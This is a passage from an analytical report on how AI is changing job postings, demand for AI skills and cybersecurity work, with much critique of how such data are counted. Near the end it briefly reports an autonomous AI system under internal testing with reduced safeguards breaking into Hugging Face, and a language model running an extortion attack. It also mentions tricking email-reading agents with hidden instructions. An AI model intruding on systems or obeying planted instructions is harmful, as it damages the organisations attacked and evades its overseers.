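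The sceptics' data also cover little of the period in which companies have used AI agents. The LinkedIn job records end in December 2024, the postings in August 2025 and the unemployment claims in October 2025. Frank and colleagues describe their result as a statement about the past, not a forecast, and note that newer studies have begun to find links between AI exposure and job outcomes that weren't detectable before.

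## How much demand is there for AI skills?

While junior hiring in exposed occupations weakened, a growing number of employers asked for AI skills. Indeed Hiring Lab found that 5.9% of US postings on the job site Indeed mentioned AI in June 2026, compared with 3.3% at the previous peak in 2022. But these postings cover very different kinds of work, and some don't ask for AI skills.

### Building AI, running it and using it

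Suppose an insurance company wants AI to draft replies to customers' claims. The people who build it are the researchers, usually at an AI company, who train the underlying model, and the software engineers who adapt it to insurance.

Other people keep the AI system running. Data engineers supply it with current policy documents, because it will give wrong answers from outdated ones. Deployment engineers connect it to the company's other software and watch for errors and rising costs. Evaluators test its answers before launch and whenever the model changes. Governance staff decide what it may do without a person's approval and check that it complies with the law. Security teams are adding similar jobs.

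Finally, claims handlers use the system, and advertisements for their jobs may now ask for experience with AI tools. If the insurer adds that line to 100 advertisements, the number of advertisements asking for AI skills rises by 100, although the company hasn't created any jobs.

The three kinds are hard to count separately, partly because one job can involve more than one of them. For example, Wang and colleagues cite an advertisement for a senior consultant to develop AI agents that search a company's documents and to deploy its software.

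Demand for the skills needed to run AI seems to be growing fast. Dynamic Business' *Show your work(flow)* reports that mentions of AI ethics and governance skills on SEEK, an Australian job site, rose by 159.6% in the year to September 2026, compared with 31.3% for generative AI. Such percentages can exaggerate small changes, though. In Employment Hero's hiring data, AI-related postings rose by 607.9% in a year but still make up only 1.10% of new listings. If the total number of listings hasn't changed, the increase added fewer than one AI-related posting per 100 listings.

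### How researchers count AI-skill postings

Most counts of demand for AI skills use software to search job postings for terms on a list, and include any posting with at least one match. In a 2025 analysis, Indeed Hiring Lab used 591 terms, including "deep learning" and "vibe coding" (writing software by describing it to an AI). About 74% of the matching postings contained the term "AI", while only 2% mentioned ChatGPT.

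The AI Index, Stanford University's annual report on the field, uses data from Lightcast, which collects job advertisements from more than 220,000 websites. According to Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (2026), a posting counts as an AI job if it lists at least one skill that Lightcast classes as AI-related, including skills in ethics and governance. Lightcast updates its list of skills every year. If it doesn't recount older postings with the new terms, some of the growth in the share of AI jobs will come from the longer list.

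The keywords also cover work that existed long before ChatGPT, such as data science and machine learning. Indeed Hiring Lab attributes the rise in the share between mid-2020 and early 2022 to these older kinds of AI. The share then fell as employers cut hiring for those roles, and rose again from mid-2023 as they began to ask for generative AI skills, reaching 4.2% at the end of 2025.

Dynamic Business' *What SEEK’s new jobs data reveals about which roles AI is taking* reports that Australian job advertisements mentioning AI skills rose by 72.6% in the year to October 2026. The total number of advertisements fell by 6.4%, so the share mentioning AI skills rose by 84%.

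### Why the counts are too high

Counting job postings that mention AI can be a misleading way to measure demand for AI skills, as a new law in Ontario shows. Since the start of 2026, Ontario employers with at least 25 staff have had to disclose in their job advertisements whether they use AI to recruit or screen candidates. Indeed Hiring Lab found that the share of Ontario postings mentioning AI rose from 9% in October 2025 to 28% in May 2026. The share rose in all 48 occupational groups that Indeed tracks, and it rose no more than average for technology jobs.

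The share in the rest of Canada rose from 4% to 12%, partly because national retailers used the same wording across the country. In nine other advanced economies, including the United States, the share averaged 7% and was rising only gradually. Ontario employers' demand for AI skills surely did not triple in seven months.

Employers elsewhere mention AI for similar reasons, though no law requires them to. For its 2025 analysis, Indeed took several hundred thousand US postings from July 2024 to June 2025 and used software to group the words around each AI mention into themes. The last column of the table applies the results to the June 2026 share of 5.9%, assuming the mix of themes hasn't changed since.

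| What the AI mention is about | Share of postings that mention AI | Implied share of all postings |
|---|---|---|
| Building AI or using it directly | 52% | 3.1% |
| No clear context | about 25% | 1.5% |
| AI tools for recruiting staff | 14% | 0.8% |
| Other, such as matching truck drivers to loads | about 9% | 0.5% |

In job postings for food preparation and service, 95% of AI mentions were about recruiting tools. Some postings mention AI without clear context, such as "we are an AI-first company". Cory Stahle, an economist at Indeed, said in Axios' *The labor market's surprising bright spot* (2026) that many employers "don't necessarily know what they want to do with AI".

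The 3.1% figure is therefore a better estimate than 5.9% of the share of postings that involve real work with AI. It still counts jobs building AI together with jobs that only involve writing prompts. It would also be too high if vague mentions and recruiting notices have become more common since mid-2025.

Researchers can also introduce errors by combining data sources. *Generative-AI and the transformation of workforce* (Popa, Oprea and Bâra, 2026) reports a sharp rise after 2021 in mentions of AI skills and a decline in mentions of routine tasks such as data entry. The study pooled 157,552 postings from public datasets, three of which contain only AI jobs. If those three cover mostly recent years, the share of postings that mention AI skills would rise even if no employer had changed its advertisements.

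### Fewer postings, different jobs or rewritten jobs?

Keyword counts measure what employers add to their job advertisements. Wang and colleagues' study of 9.4 million US postings also shows what employers remove, and it separates changes in the mix of jobs from changes in the tasks listed for similar jobs.

Suppose half of all postings in 2021 are for writers, whose tasks score 0.8 for AI exposure, and half are for warehouse staff, whose tasks score 0.2. The average is 0.5. A few years later, only 40% of postings are for writers, and employers have dropped enough tasks that AI can do to lower the writers' score to 0.7. The average is now 0.4, a fall of 0.1:

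- The different mix of jobs accounts for a fall of 0.06, which is what would have happened if the scores had stayed the same.
- The rewritten tasks account for a fall of 0.05, which is what would have happened if the mix had stayed the same.
- The overlap adds back 0.01, because the rewriting affects fewer postings now that there are fewer for writers.

The real results since the third quarter of 2023 differ by seniority:

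| Postings | Different mix of jobs | Rewritten tasks | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 60% | 18% | 22% |
| Intermediate | 48% | 45% | 7% |
| Senior | 71% | 24% | 5% |
| All | 52% | 39% | 9% |

These percentages compare the sizes of the three effects and ignore whether each one raised or lowered exposure, so they aren't exact shares of the decline. The seniority labels are also imprecise, because Lightcast classes a posting as junior or senior only if the text clearly says so. This leaves 87% of the sample as "intermediate", probably including many entry-level jobs.

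The timing suggests that the rewriting effect and the job-mix effect have different causes. Rewriting was close to zero until the third quarter of 2023, when the first business version of ChatGPT appeared, and has grown since, which fits a response to AI. But senior postings began to shift away from exposed jobs in the second quarter of 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and rising interest rates fit that timing better. When Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis within each industry, to exclude the general decline in technology and finance, the rewriting effect hardly changed and the job-mix effect shrank but remained.

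Average exposure fell slightly, from 0.404 before ChatGPT's release to 0.389 afterwards. Because the method uses each job's share of postings, it can't show whether the total number of postings fell.

Studies that do look at totals disagree. Dodini and Smith's Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas article, *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, compares Texas occupations within the same industry. For every additional 10 percentage points of an occupation's tasks that AI can automate, postings had fallen by about 8% by early 2025, relative to other occupations. Firms present in the data throughout cut postings by a similar amount, so new companies that need fewer staff don't explain the fall. Dodini and Smith estimate that AI reduced all online postings in Texas by 1.8% in 2024 and 2.6% in 2025.

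A research note from the Federal Reserve (2026) found that AI had not contributed even modestly to the national slowdown in postings. Employers had offset any decline in some occupations by advertising other jobs. The New York Fed's *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026) used Lightcast postings and exposure scores from Anthropic, as the Dallas study did. It found that postings for exposed occupations began to fall behind before ChatGPT's release, and that the gap stopped widening after 2023.

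Part of the disagreement may come from how Dodini and Smith calculate the total. They start from the gap between more and less exposed occupations, which can widen even when total postings are unchanged. Comparing occupations within an industry also doesn't remove a decline that started before ChatGPT. So the evidence that employers have changed which jobs they advertise, and what those jobs involve, is stronger than the evidence that AI has reduced total postings.

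### Do AI skills raise pay?

Much of an advertised premium, like the 14.9% for AI skills in US security jobs, can come from who is hiring and at what level. In this invented example, AI skills raise pay by exactly 5% in every kind of job:

| Type of job | Pay without AI skills | Pay with AI skills | Postings that don't ask for AI skills | Postings that do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior, small employer | $60,000 | $63,000 | 40 | 10 |
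| Senior, small employer | $90,000 | $94,500 | 30 | 20 |
| Junior, large employer | $80,000 | $84,000 | 20 | 20 |
| Senior, large employer | $120,000 | $126,000 | 10 | 50 |
| Average | $79,000 | $105,000 | | |

In a hypothetical labor market, postings that ask for AI skills pay 33% more on average, but learning those skills would raise a worker's pay by only 5%. Comparing senior jobs only with other senior jobs still gives a 20% premium, because large employers pay more and ask for AI skills more often. Real employers differ too. Indeed's *Beyond the Headlines* reports that AI-related postings come from a tiny share of employers, so any premium partly reflects what those companies pay.

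Comparing job advertisements within the same company and level can still mislead, because those that ask for AI skills may also ask for programming or management experience. Researchers can avoid this problem with a résumé experiment, in which they send employers applications that are identical except that some, chosen at random, list AI skills. They then compare how many interviews each version gets. Because the choice is random, differences in seniority or employer can't explain the result. However, the experiment measures interviews rather than pay, and any advantage could disappear once most applicants list the same skill.

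Pay in AI-exposed jobs is a separate question, because an exposed job may not require AI skills. Four-Leaf, a company that sells interview preparation, summarizes Indeed's pay data in *Is AI pushing pay down?* (2026). It reports that advertised pay has risen faster in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed, but that the gap shrinks to 2.4% on closer analysis. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found little difference in base pay growth in the payroll records they studied.

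AI skills could still command a premium if few people had them. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) found that under 1% of job searches in early 2026 were for AI roles, while nearly 5% of postings mentioned AI. This comparison overstates any shortage, because the count of postings uses a broader list of keywords. Also, a marketer who uses AI every day would probably search for marketing jobs.

### How "prompt engineer" became a skill

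A prompt is the instruction a person gives an AI model. Early chatbots were sensitive to wording, and asking one to work step by step could turn a wrong answer into a right one. In 2023, a few companies advertised for "prompt engineers", specialists in writing prompts, some at salaries above $300,000. Commentators described prompt engineering as a new career open to people who couldn't program.

The job of prompt specialist had two weaknesses. Newer models handled loosely worded requests better, so prompting tricks mattered less, and a good prompt for drafting a contract depends mostly on knowing what the contract should say, which a lawyer knows better than a prompt specialist. Careful wording and testing still matter in software that sends the same prompt thousands of times a day, but the engineers who build and evaluate the system can do that work.

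Prompt engineering has spread as a skill even as "prompt engineer" has faded as a job title. Mentions of prompt engineering in SEEK's job advertisements were up 150% in its September 2026 report. In Indeed's 2025 analysis, more than 60% of the AI mentions in marketing, management, and arts and entertainment postings were about building AI or using it directly. According to Indeed, these workers mostly use AI through prompts rather than develop it.

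Someone who began a degree in 2023 to become a prompt engineer would have graduated into a market with few such jobs, though the skill would still have been useful elsewhere. The US Census index of job titles would not show most of this change because it doesn't record new skills within existing occupations.

### AI work that doesn't need a computing degree

AI models learn from examples that people prepare. Data labellers mark objects in images, compare chatbot answers and write sample answers. Basic labelling needs little training, but AI companies also pay doctors, lawyers and other specialists to check answers in their fields. Much of this is contract work through online platforms, so data on job postings covers it poorly. The work can also stop when a project ends.

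AI runs in data centres, large buildings full of computers that need a lot of power and cooling. Indeed's June 2026 report describes a surge in job postings related to building them, including for installation and maintenance workers with specialised electrical knowledge. On SEEK, data centre job advertisements rose by 78.7% in the year to October 2026.

Keyword counts miss many of these jobs because an advertisement for an electrician may not mention AI. These jobs increase demand for people in the trades, though construction work lasts only as long as companies keep building.

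### How the number of AI roles compares with the number of exposed jobs

US employers had 7.7 million openings in October 2026, according to Inside INdiana Business' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October, most since 2024* (2026). If Indeed's shares hold for all of them, about 450,000 mention AI and about 240,000 involve building AI or using it directly. The number of new AI roles must be smaller, because many of the 240,000 are existing jobs with an added requirement.

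By comparison, the New York Fed found that just under 10% of US workers are in highly exposed occupations, those scoring at least 0.4 out of 1 on Anthropic's measure. That is up to 16 million of roughly 160 million workers. A 1% fall in employment in those occupations would remove up to 160,000 jobs, equal to two-thirds of all the openings that involve real work with AI.

This comparison is approximate because openings are counted at one point in time, while employers fill and replace them throughout the year. The two groups also overlap, since a software developer's job can both be highly exposed to AI and require AI skills. About 40% of workers are in occupations where the New York Fed found no exposure.

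Indeed's researchers think AI-related roles may explain much of the recent recovery in software developer postings. But in June 2026 those postings were still about 27% below their February 2020 level, and marketing and data analysis postings had fallen by roughly 30% or more.

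## Is demand for cybersecurity workers rising or falling?

US employers advertised about a quarter fewer cybersecurity jobs in the first nine months of 2026 than a year earlier, but almost as many as in 2024, according to CyberSN. Other counts show security postings still rising, and for years the industry has reported a shortage of millions of workers. Some of these figures are compatible because they measure different things, but two of the posting counts conflict even for the same months.

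### Three counts of security postings

The 9.5% rise in the Cisco report comes from the job site Indeed. Glassdoor, another job site, found an 11% rise, according to The Star's *One job that is growing in the AI era?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. The 26.4% fall comes from CyberSN, which uses listings from the data provider JobSpikr.

| | Cisco report | Glassdoor | CyberSN |
|---|---|---|---|
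| Change on a year earlier | +9.5% | +11% | −26.4% |
| Months | October 2025 to March 2026 | January to March 2026 | January to September 2026 |
| Place | G7 countries | Not stated | United States |
| Listings from | Indeed | Glassdoor | JobSpikr |
| Duplicates | Not stated | Not stated | Removed |
| Sorts postings by | Job title | Not stated | Work described |

The Cisco report and CyberSN's data conflict even over the same six months, October 2025 to March 2026. The Cisco report shows a 9.5% rise, while CyberSN's count fell by at least 12%. Subtracting CyberSN's nine-month totals from its full-year totals leaves 93,227 postings for October to December 2024 and 72,146 for the same months of 2025, a fall of 23%. Its counts for January, February and March 2026 were also lower than a year earlier.

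Geography probably explains only part of the discrepancy. Suppose the United States accounts for 60% of security postings in the G7. If US postings fell by 12%, postings in the other six countries would have to rise by about 42% for the G7 total to grow by 9.5%.

Indeed's count of postings can also rise or fall as employers switch to or from rival sites, even when the number of vacancies doesn't change. Independent counts have a similar problem. The Canadian Cybersecurity Network counted more postings in the third quarter of 2026 than before, but it warned that the comparison is limited because it now covers more job boards, according to EconoTimes' *Canadian Cybersecurity Postings Rise as Junior Share Falls to 1.5%* (2026).

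Duplicate listings can also distort the trend. An employer that lists one vacancy on three websites creates three listings, so a count that includes duplicates will rise if employers start advertising each job on more websites.

Counting jobs by title and counting them by work can also give different results. If a company renames 50 "systems engineer" vacancies "security engineer" without changing the work, the count by title rises by 50 while the count by work stays the same. CyberSN's method also includes people whom a search for security titles could miss, such as privacy lawyers.

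CyberSN's count is the better guide for the United States because it covers more months, removes duplicates and gives totals as well as percentages. The two counts that show a rise are also not fully independent, since Recruit Holdings owns both Indeed and Glassdoor.

All three publishers have a commercial interest in the subject. CyberSN sells recruitment services and workforce analysis. Its finding that the market is shrinking is a little more credible because it is awkward for a recruiter to report. The companies behind the Cisco report include Cisco, IBM, Google and Microsoft, which sell security and AI products, and Pearson and Cornerstone, which sell training. Indeed and Glassdoor sell job advertising. These companies benefit if people believe that demand for security workers is growing.

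### How the base year changes the result

CyberSN's total for 2026 looks very different depending on the year it is compared with:

| January to September | Postings | 2026 compared with that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 273,498 | −13.8% |
| 2024 | 244,911 | −3.7% |
| 2025 | 320,210 | −26.4% |
| 2026 | 235,786 | |

Zorz (2026) reports in *The cyber talent shortage?* that cybersecurity job postings rose 31% in 2025, then fell in 2026 to slightly below their level before the rise.

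The Indeed data show no such swing. Postings in the G7 grew by 6.8% between April and September 2025, while CyberSN's US count grew by 31% in the first nine months of that year. Some of the 2025 jump, and so some of the 2026 fall, may therefore have come from changes in JobSpikr's listings rather than in the number of jobs employers posted.

CyberSN's researchers said it was unclear whether the fall in postings reflects weaker demand or a return to normal after a strong year (Coker, 2026, *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26%, Hitting Four Year Low*). Postings in the first three quarters of 2026 were within 1.5% of one another, so they seem to have settled at a lower level. September was the only month when postings exceeded their 2025 level, by fewer than 400. CyberSN projects between 288,911 and 325,540 postings for the full year, and even the higher number is below the total for any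 year since 2023.

Claims about demand can also go out of date quickly. CyberSeek (2025), a US careers site, announced that employers' demand for security workers was outpacing supply. It based this on job postings from April 2024 to March 2025, before the decline began. The postings came from Lightcast, which sells labour-market data.

The steady quarterly totals are evidence against a general hiring boom caused by AI hacking tools. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and OpenAI announced a similar one a week later. By May, according to The Star, some executive search firms were turning clients away, and one recruiter said requests had risen five- to sevenfold since the previous autumn. The Indeed and Glassdoor figures stop in March, so they can't show any effect of Mythos. CyberSN's figures cover the next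 six months, when total postings hardly changed.

Advertised demand fell even for chief information security officers (CISOs), who run a company's security. Postings dropped from 4,632 in the first nine months of 2025 to 2,832 in the same period of 2026, though they rose by 19.5% between the second and third quarters of 2026. Headhunters could still have been busier, because companies often fill these jobs without advertising them. But headhunters earn fees from these searches, which gives them an interest in reporting strong demand, and a boom in executive hiring affects few graduates directly.

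### Which security jobs gained and which lost

CyberSN sorts security work into ten functions. The largest is defence, which covers the engineers and analysts who run and monitor security systems. Applying its percentage shares to the totals for January to September gives approximate numbers of postings:

| Function | Share, 2023 | Share, 2026 | Postings, 2023 | Postings, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
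| Defence | 47.1% | 41.5% | 128,800 | 97,900 | −24% |
| Governance, risk and compliance | 9.4% | 14.8% | 25,700 | 34,900 | +36% |
| Product security | 14.3% | 12.8% | 39,100 | 30,200 | −23% |
| All others | 29.2% | 30.9% | 79,900 | 72,900 | −9% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 273,500 | 235,800 | −14% |

Postings in governance, risk and compliance grew in number as well as in share, and about a quarter of them are entry-level. But Zorz reports that much of the gain came from privacy and cybersecurity attorneys, who need a law degree, so the growth may help a student who wants to audit security systems less than the total suggests. Postings for compliance analysts still rose by 9.5% between the second and third quarters of 2026, and those for cyber risk analysts by 20.2%.

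AI is an obvious possible cause of the decline in defence, which includes the SOC analysts whose alert sorting AI agents are taking over, but posting counts can't show whether it is responsible. Product security, whose engineers make software safer as companies build it, shrank by almost as much. Some more specialised work also shrank, and postings for penetration testers, whom companies pay to try to break into their own systems, fell by nearly half in a year.

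A shrinking area of cybersecurity can still have many openings. CyberSN counted 24,317 postings in 2026 for DevSecOps engineers, who build security checks into software development. These postings made up a tenth of all security postings and most of those in product security.

New AI roles are growing fast but are too few to make up for the losses. Postings for AI security engineers rose by 268% in a year, to about 2,400. They increased by roughly 1,750 from 2025, while total security postings fell by about 84,400. The Cisco report includes an even faster-growing title, digital forensics analyst, up 453%, but found only 150 to 200 forensics postings per half-year that listed AI skills across the G7.

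### How many security postings ask for AI skills?

In the Cisco report, the share of security postings that require AI skills doubled in a year, from 14.2% to 28.5%, but in CyberSN's data, the share that mention AI or machine learning fell from 15.1% to 14.6%.

The two sources' figures were close at first, at 14.2% for October 2024 to March 2025 and 15.1% for January to September 2025. They diverged during 2025, and by August the Indeed series behind the Cisco figure had passed 25%. Ontario's disclosure law can't explain the divergence because it took effect months later.

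Different search terms may explain some of the gap. The Cisco figure uses Indeed Hiring Lab's keyword method, which also counts vague mentions of AI and notices about recruiting tools. In Indeed's analysis of US postings, only 52% of mentions were about building AI or using it directly. If the same were true of security postings, about 15% of them would involve real work with AI, not 28.5%. CyberSN also counts mentions, so the same adjustment would lower its figure to about 8%.

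The share of cybersecurity postings that mention AI also depends on the mix of jobs counted. Among CyberSN's postings, AI appears in 23.3% of those for offensive roles, such as penetration testing, 19.8% of those in governance, risk and compliance, and 11.3% of those in defence. So a count with fewer defence jobs would show a higher overall share.

CyberSN's percentage held steady, but the number of security postings mentioning AI fell from about 48,400 in the first nine months of 2025 to about 34,400 in the same period of 2026, because there were fewer postings overall. But the share had reached 20.0% by September 2026, so the two sources' figures may be starting to converge. For now, the claim that AI skills have become a standard requirement depends on the higher count, which comes from companies that sell AI products and training.

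### What official figures cover

Official statistics cover security work poorly, though the agencies that produce them have no product to sell. The *Cybersecurity Workforce Supply and Demand Report* (2024), from the US National Science Foundation's statistics agency (NCSES), found that attempts to measure the workforce had relied on private and administrative data providers that used different methods and definitions. The agency proposed combining job titles with the activities people do at work, and estimated a range for the size of the workforce.

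The regular US figures cover one occupation, information security analysts. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates, from its survey of employers, that their number rose nearly 10%, from about 164,000 in May 2022 to about 179,000 in May 2024. But CyberSN's annual count of job postings fell by 4%, from 353,368 in 2023 to 338,138 in 2024. Employment can grow while postings fall because it also depends on how many people leave.

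These estimates react slowly to changes in hiring, because each one pools three years of survey responses. They also predate the jump in postings in 2025 and the fall that followed.

The official occupation, information security analyst, is also much narrower than the field. CyberSN counted nearly twice as many security postings in 2024 as there were information security analysts in the country. Many of those postings must have been for jobs that the government classifies under other occupations, such as software developers, network engineers and lawyers. A strong official figure for analysts therefore doesn't guarantee a strong market for everyone who studies security.

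### Where the shortage of 4.8 million came from

The best-known evidence of a worker shortage comes from ISC2, a non-profit membership organisation that runs professional exams in cybersecurity. ISC2 (2018) estimated that the world was short of about 2.93 million security professionals, 2.14 million of them in the Asia-Pacific region. By 2023 the estimate was roughly four million, which *Key Findings from the ISC2 Cybersecurity Workforce Study*, a page on the US government careers site NICCS, presented as a reason to enter the field. The 2024 estimate was about 4.76 million, according to Government Technology.

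The workforce gap is the number of people that security staff say their organisations need, minus the number already working. For its 2024 estimate, ISC2 surveyed almost 16,000 practitioners and decision-makers, then combined their answers with projections from earlier years and outside data to produce a US figure (ISC2, 2024). It used the United States as a baseline for other countries, most of which had no reliable outside data, so any error in the US estimate would affect the others too.

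The figure of 10.2 million professionals needed worldwide, in BetaNews' *Cyber workforce size stalls despite skills shortages* (2024), is the sum of the workforce gap and an existing workforce of 5.5 million. But ISC2 included China and India in the gap and left them out of the workforce, because it lacked reliable sources for them. The total and the conclusion that almost half of the necessary jobs are empty therefore don't describe any one set of countries.

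The gap reflects how many more workers respondents say they need, not the number of vacancies. In ISC2's *Employers Must Act Cybersecurity Workforce Growth Stalls as Skills Gaps Widen* (2024), the active workforce had stopped growing, so the 19% rise in the gap came from respondents saying they needed more people. For the first time, respondents named lack of budget as the main cause of staff shortages, so much of the gap was work that employers wouldn't pay for.

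### Why ISC2 stopped publishing the gap

ISC2 (2025) left the estimate out of its next study, explaining that respondents in both 2024 and 2025 had rated the need for critical skills above the need for more people. An organisation can have a skills gap even with every post filled, if its staff lack particular abilities, such as securing cloud systems.

In the survey, the share of respondents reporting critical or significant skills needs rose from 44% to 59% in a year, while the share who said they had the right number of staff rose from 30% to 34%. AI was the most common skills need, at 41%, followed by cloud security at 36%. About 33% said their organisations couldn't afford enough staff, 39% reported hiring freezes and 24% reported layoffs in their security teams.

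ISC2 has over 265,000 certified members and associates, according to ISC2 (2025), the press release for the study. It has an interest in reports of a shortage of either people or skills, because the first encourages newcomers to take its exams and the second encourages existing staff to take more of them. Its respondents work in security, and those on understaffed teams have good reason to say they need more colleagues. They may still be right about the risks, but their answers are better evidence of how stretched security teams feel than of how many jobs are available.

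IANS's *The Cybersecurity Skills Gap Isn't What You Think* (2026) argues that the skills gap begins with employers' outdated hiring criteria, so more candidates wouldn't close it. It reports that 79% of security professionals hold at least one certification, but 44% say certifications have done little or nothing for their careers. Employers want people who can work with other departments and explain security to managers, which no certificate covers. IANS sells advice and research to security leaders, so it too benefits if they decide to rethink their hiring. The 44% figure also doesn't show that certifications are useless to beginners, who may need one to get an interview.

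### How a shortage can leave beginners without jobs

Suppose a hospital has ten security staff. Its security manager tells a survey that the team needs 14 because nobody has time to check the network at night. The finance department approves one new post, and the manager advertises for someone with five years' experience in cloud security because the team is too busy to train a beginner. The hospital then has a workforce gap of four and one job posting, but no openings for graduates. If it can't find a suitable candidate, the manager can truthfully complain of a shortage while rejecting 200 applications from graduates.

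In ISC2's 2025 survey, 30% of respondents blamed skills shortages on being unable to find people with the right skills, and 29% on lacking the budget to hire enough people. A quarter said they had no time or resources to train their staff. Openings for beginners are correspondingly scarce. They make up 11 of the 728 postings in the Canadian count and 0.7% of those in the Cisco report, which counts only jobs with junior titles as beginner openings.

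ISC2 warned in 2024 that new talent had too few entry points, according to ASIS International, an association for security professionals. ASIS also reported LinkedIn data showing fewer new security job postings in the United States, France and Singapore. If most employers leave training to others, experienced staff will stay scarce no matter how many graduates want to enter the field.

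## How is AI changing the work of security teams?

Security teams are handing much of their routine work to AI agents, which lowers the number of people they need. That number could rise because attackers are using AI too and companies now have their own AI systems to protect. Survey estimates of how many employers have cut staff vary widely.

### Which tasks agents have taken over

When a laptop contacts an internet address that nobody in the company has used before, a security tool may raise an alert. Traditionally, a SOC analyst would look up the address, check whether other machines had contacted it, see what the laptop's owner had recently installed, and follow a written procedure to close the case or pass it on. An agent can now carry out all of these steps. According to Cisco, agents now generally do well at sorting alerts, matching them against threat information and following standard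 decision trees.

Pogorelec (2026), in *AI is taking cybersecurity jobs at junior and experienced levels alike*, describes how Barracuda, a security software company, expects the work to divide over the next year. Agents will connect related events and suggest responses, while people investigate attacks that are harder to detect and make the decisions during an incident. Put together, the two accounts give roughly this division:

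| Task | What agents do | What analysts do |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting alerts | Gather the background and close routine cases | Take the cases an agent can't settle |
| Comparing evidence | Match alerts with known threats and with one another | Judge what a pattern means for the organisation |
| Set procedures | Run the steps | Decide which steps need a person's approval |
| Unusual investigations | Fetch records and suggest leads | Decide what to look for |
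| Incidents | Suggest a response | Choose the response and answer for the result |

Analysts also have to check what the agents did, which is difficult because real attacks are rare. For example, a team might receive 10,000 alerts a month, 20 of them from real attacks. If its agent passes on 19 of those 20, along with 2% of the harmless alerts, the analysts look at about 220 alerts instead of 10,000, but one real attack is among the roughly 9,780 the agent closed. If they reopened 200 of those at random, they would have a 2% chance of finding it.

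Cisco suggests starting an agent on one category of alert, comparing its results with those of human analysts, and giving it more authority only if it does well. Analysts also need to keep the technical knowledge that the agent seems to make unnecessary, because they can't judge its interpretation of network traffic unless they can interpret the traffic themselves.

AI agents have automated the most security work at companies that monitor many customers. One such company, Arctic Wolf, says that agents resolve 60% of its customers' security investigations without a person, according to Information Age's *AI is killing off entry-level cybersecurity jobs* (2026). People and AI share 38%, up from 1% a year earlier, and people handle 2% alone. Arctic Wolf sells this service, so the 60% figure is partly marketing. It also measures the share of cases, not the share of working hours. If 60 simple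 cases used to take ten minutes each and 40 harder ones took two hours each, automating all the simple ones would save only 10 of 90 hours.

### Has the work become lighter?

Security professionals report mixed changes in how much time they spend on hands-on work. In May 2026, ISC2 (2026) surveyed 856 who use AI in their jobs. Over the previous year, 35% said they had spent less time on hands-on work, 32% said more, and 33% said there was no change. The difference between "less" and "more" could be due to chance.

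Checking AI's work probably explains some of this. About 63% of respondents spent more time reviewing AI's output, and 65% spent more time deciding whether to trust its recommendations. Nearly nine in ten said AI recommendations had led to a wrong outcome at their organisation, though that doesn't show how often it happened. Half said their organisation held a person responsible for these outcomes, while 18% said responsibility was ambiguous or nobody clearly had it.

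In a survey of security professionals, 48% said AI had reduced their stress and 32% said it had increased it. Of those whose stress had increased, 74% spent extra time on validation, compared with 57% of those whose stress had fallen. But the checking may not be what causes the stress, because stressful jobs may also be the ones where mistakes matter most. The survey left out professionals who don't use AI, so it can't show how much of the field has changed.

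### Faster attacks and more to protect

Security teams now face attacks carried out by AI systems, and Cisco describes two such incidents from July 2026. The security company Sysdig documented an extortion attack that a language model ran from start to finish. Then Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken in. OpenAI confirmed that the system was its own. The company had been testing its models internally, including an unreleased one, with some of their safeguards reduced.

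The extortion attack got in through an internet-facing service that its owner hadn't updated. IBM found a 44% rise in attacks on applications open to the public, and attributed this to missing login controls and AI tools that find weaknesses. So a lot of the extra work is ordinary maintenance done faster. According to Information Age, Australia's signals intelligence agency warned that defenders once had months to fix a known flaw and now have days or sometimes hours.

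AI also changes the bottleneck in security work. When an expert needed several weeks to find a software flaw, a company's engineers could usually repair flaws as fast as anyone reported them. If AI finds hundreds in an afternoon, somebody has to decide which ones an attacker could exploit and which to fix first.

Security teams also have to protect their companies' own AI systems. An agent that can read email and customer records is useful to an attacker who can trick it, for example by hiding instructions in a message it will read. IBM's 2025 study of data breaches, cited by Cisco, found that 97% of organisations with an AI-related security incident lacked basic controls on access to their AI. One in five breached organisations had a breach involving AI tools that staff had adopted without approval.

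More threats don't necessarily mean more jobs, though. Cisco surveyed 8,000 security leaders in May 2026 and let them choose up to three investment priorities for the next two years. AI-powered defence came first, chosen by 36%, and investment in people tied for fourth, at 25%. Half of the organisations in Barracuda's survey expected security staff to support growing digital operations without extra resources. Total US security job postings barely changed in the months after Anthropic announced its Mythos model.

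Australian figures leave it unclear whether the workload is growing. The signals agency helped with over 1,500 incidents in 2025–26, 20% more than the year before. But companies reported 667 data breaches to the privacy regulator in the first half of 2026, almost the same as the 662 in the previous six months. Breaches that affected at least a million people rose from 4 to 11, so attacks may be getting more damaging rather than more common.

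Agents will also meet some of the new demand for security work. Rob Lee, chief AI officer of the security training company SANS Institute, argues that agents can help organisations such as water utilities that can't afford a large security team (SC Media, *AI-related job cuts mostly hit entry-level roles, as AI skills become essential*, 2026). An agent there would improve security without replacing anyone, but it wouldn't create many jobs either.

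### Why one survey reports 16% and another 56%

Two large surveys in 2026 asked organisations whether AI had reduced their security staff. In SANS Institute's *The Evolving Cyber Workforce* (2026), 16% reported headcount cuts. In a Barracuda survey cited in Mushegian's *How AI is reshaping the cybersecurity skills gap* (2026), 56% reported AI-linked reductions.

| | SANS Institute | Barracuda |
|---|---|---|
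| Respondents | 947 security leaders and HR staff | 2,000 IT and security decision-makers |
| Organisations | From small businesses to over 100,000 staff | 100 to 2,000 staff |
| Published | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| Question | Top impacts of AI on the team, choosing up to three | Whether AI had affected security headcount "at all" |
| Share reporting cuts | 16% | 56% |

The differences between the two surveys' questions could alone produce most of the difference in their results. If an analyst resigns and her manager doesn't replace her because an agent now sorts the alerts, the manager could reasonably answer yes to Barracuda's question. In the SANS survey, the same manager could use all three choices on less manual analysis (which 49% of respondents picked), automated workflows (48%) and new AI responsibilities (36%), leaving none to report the lost position.

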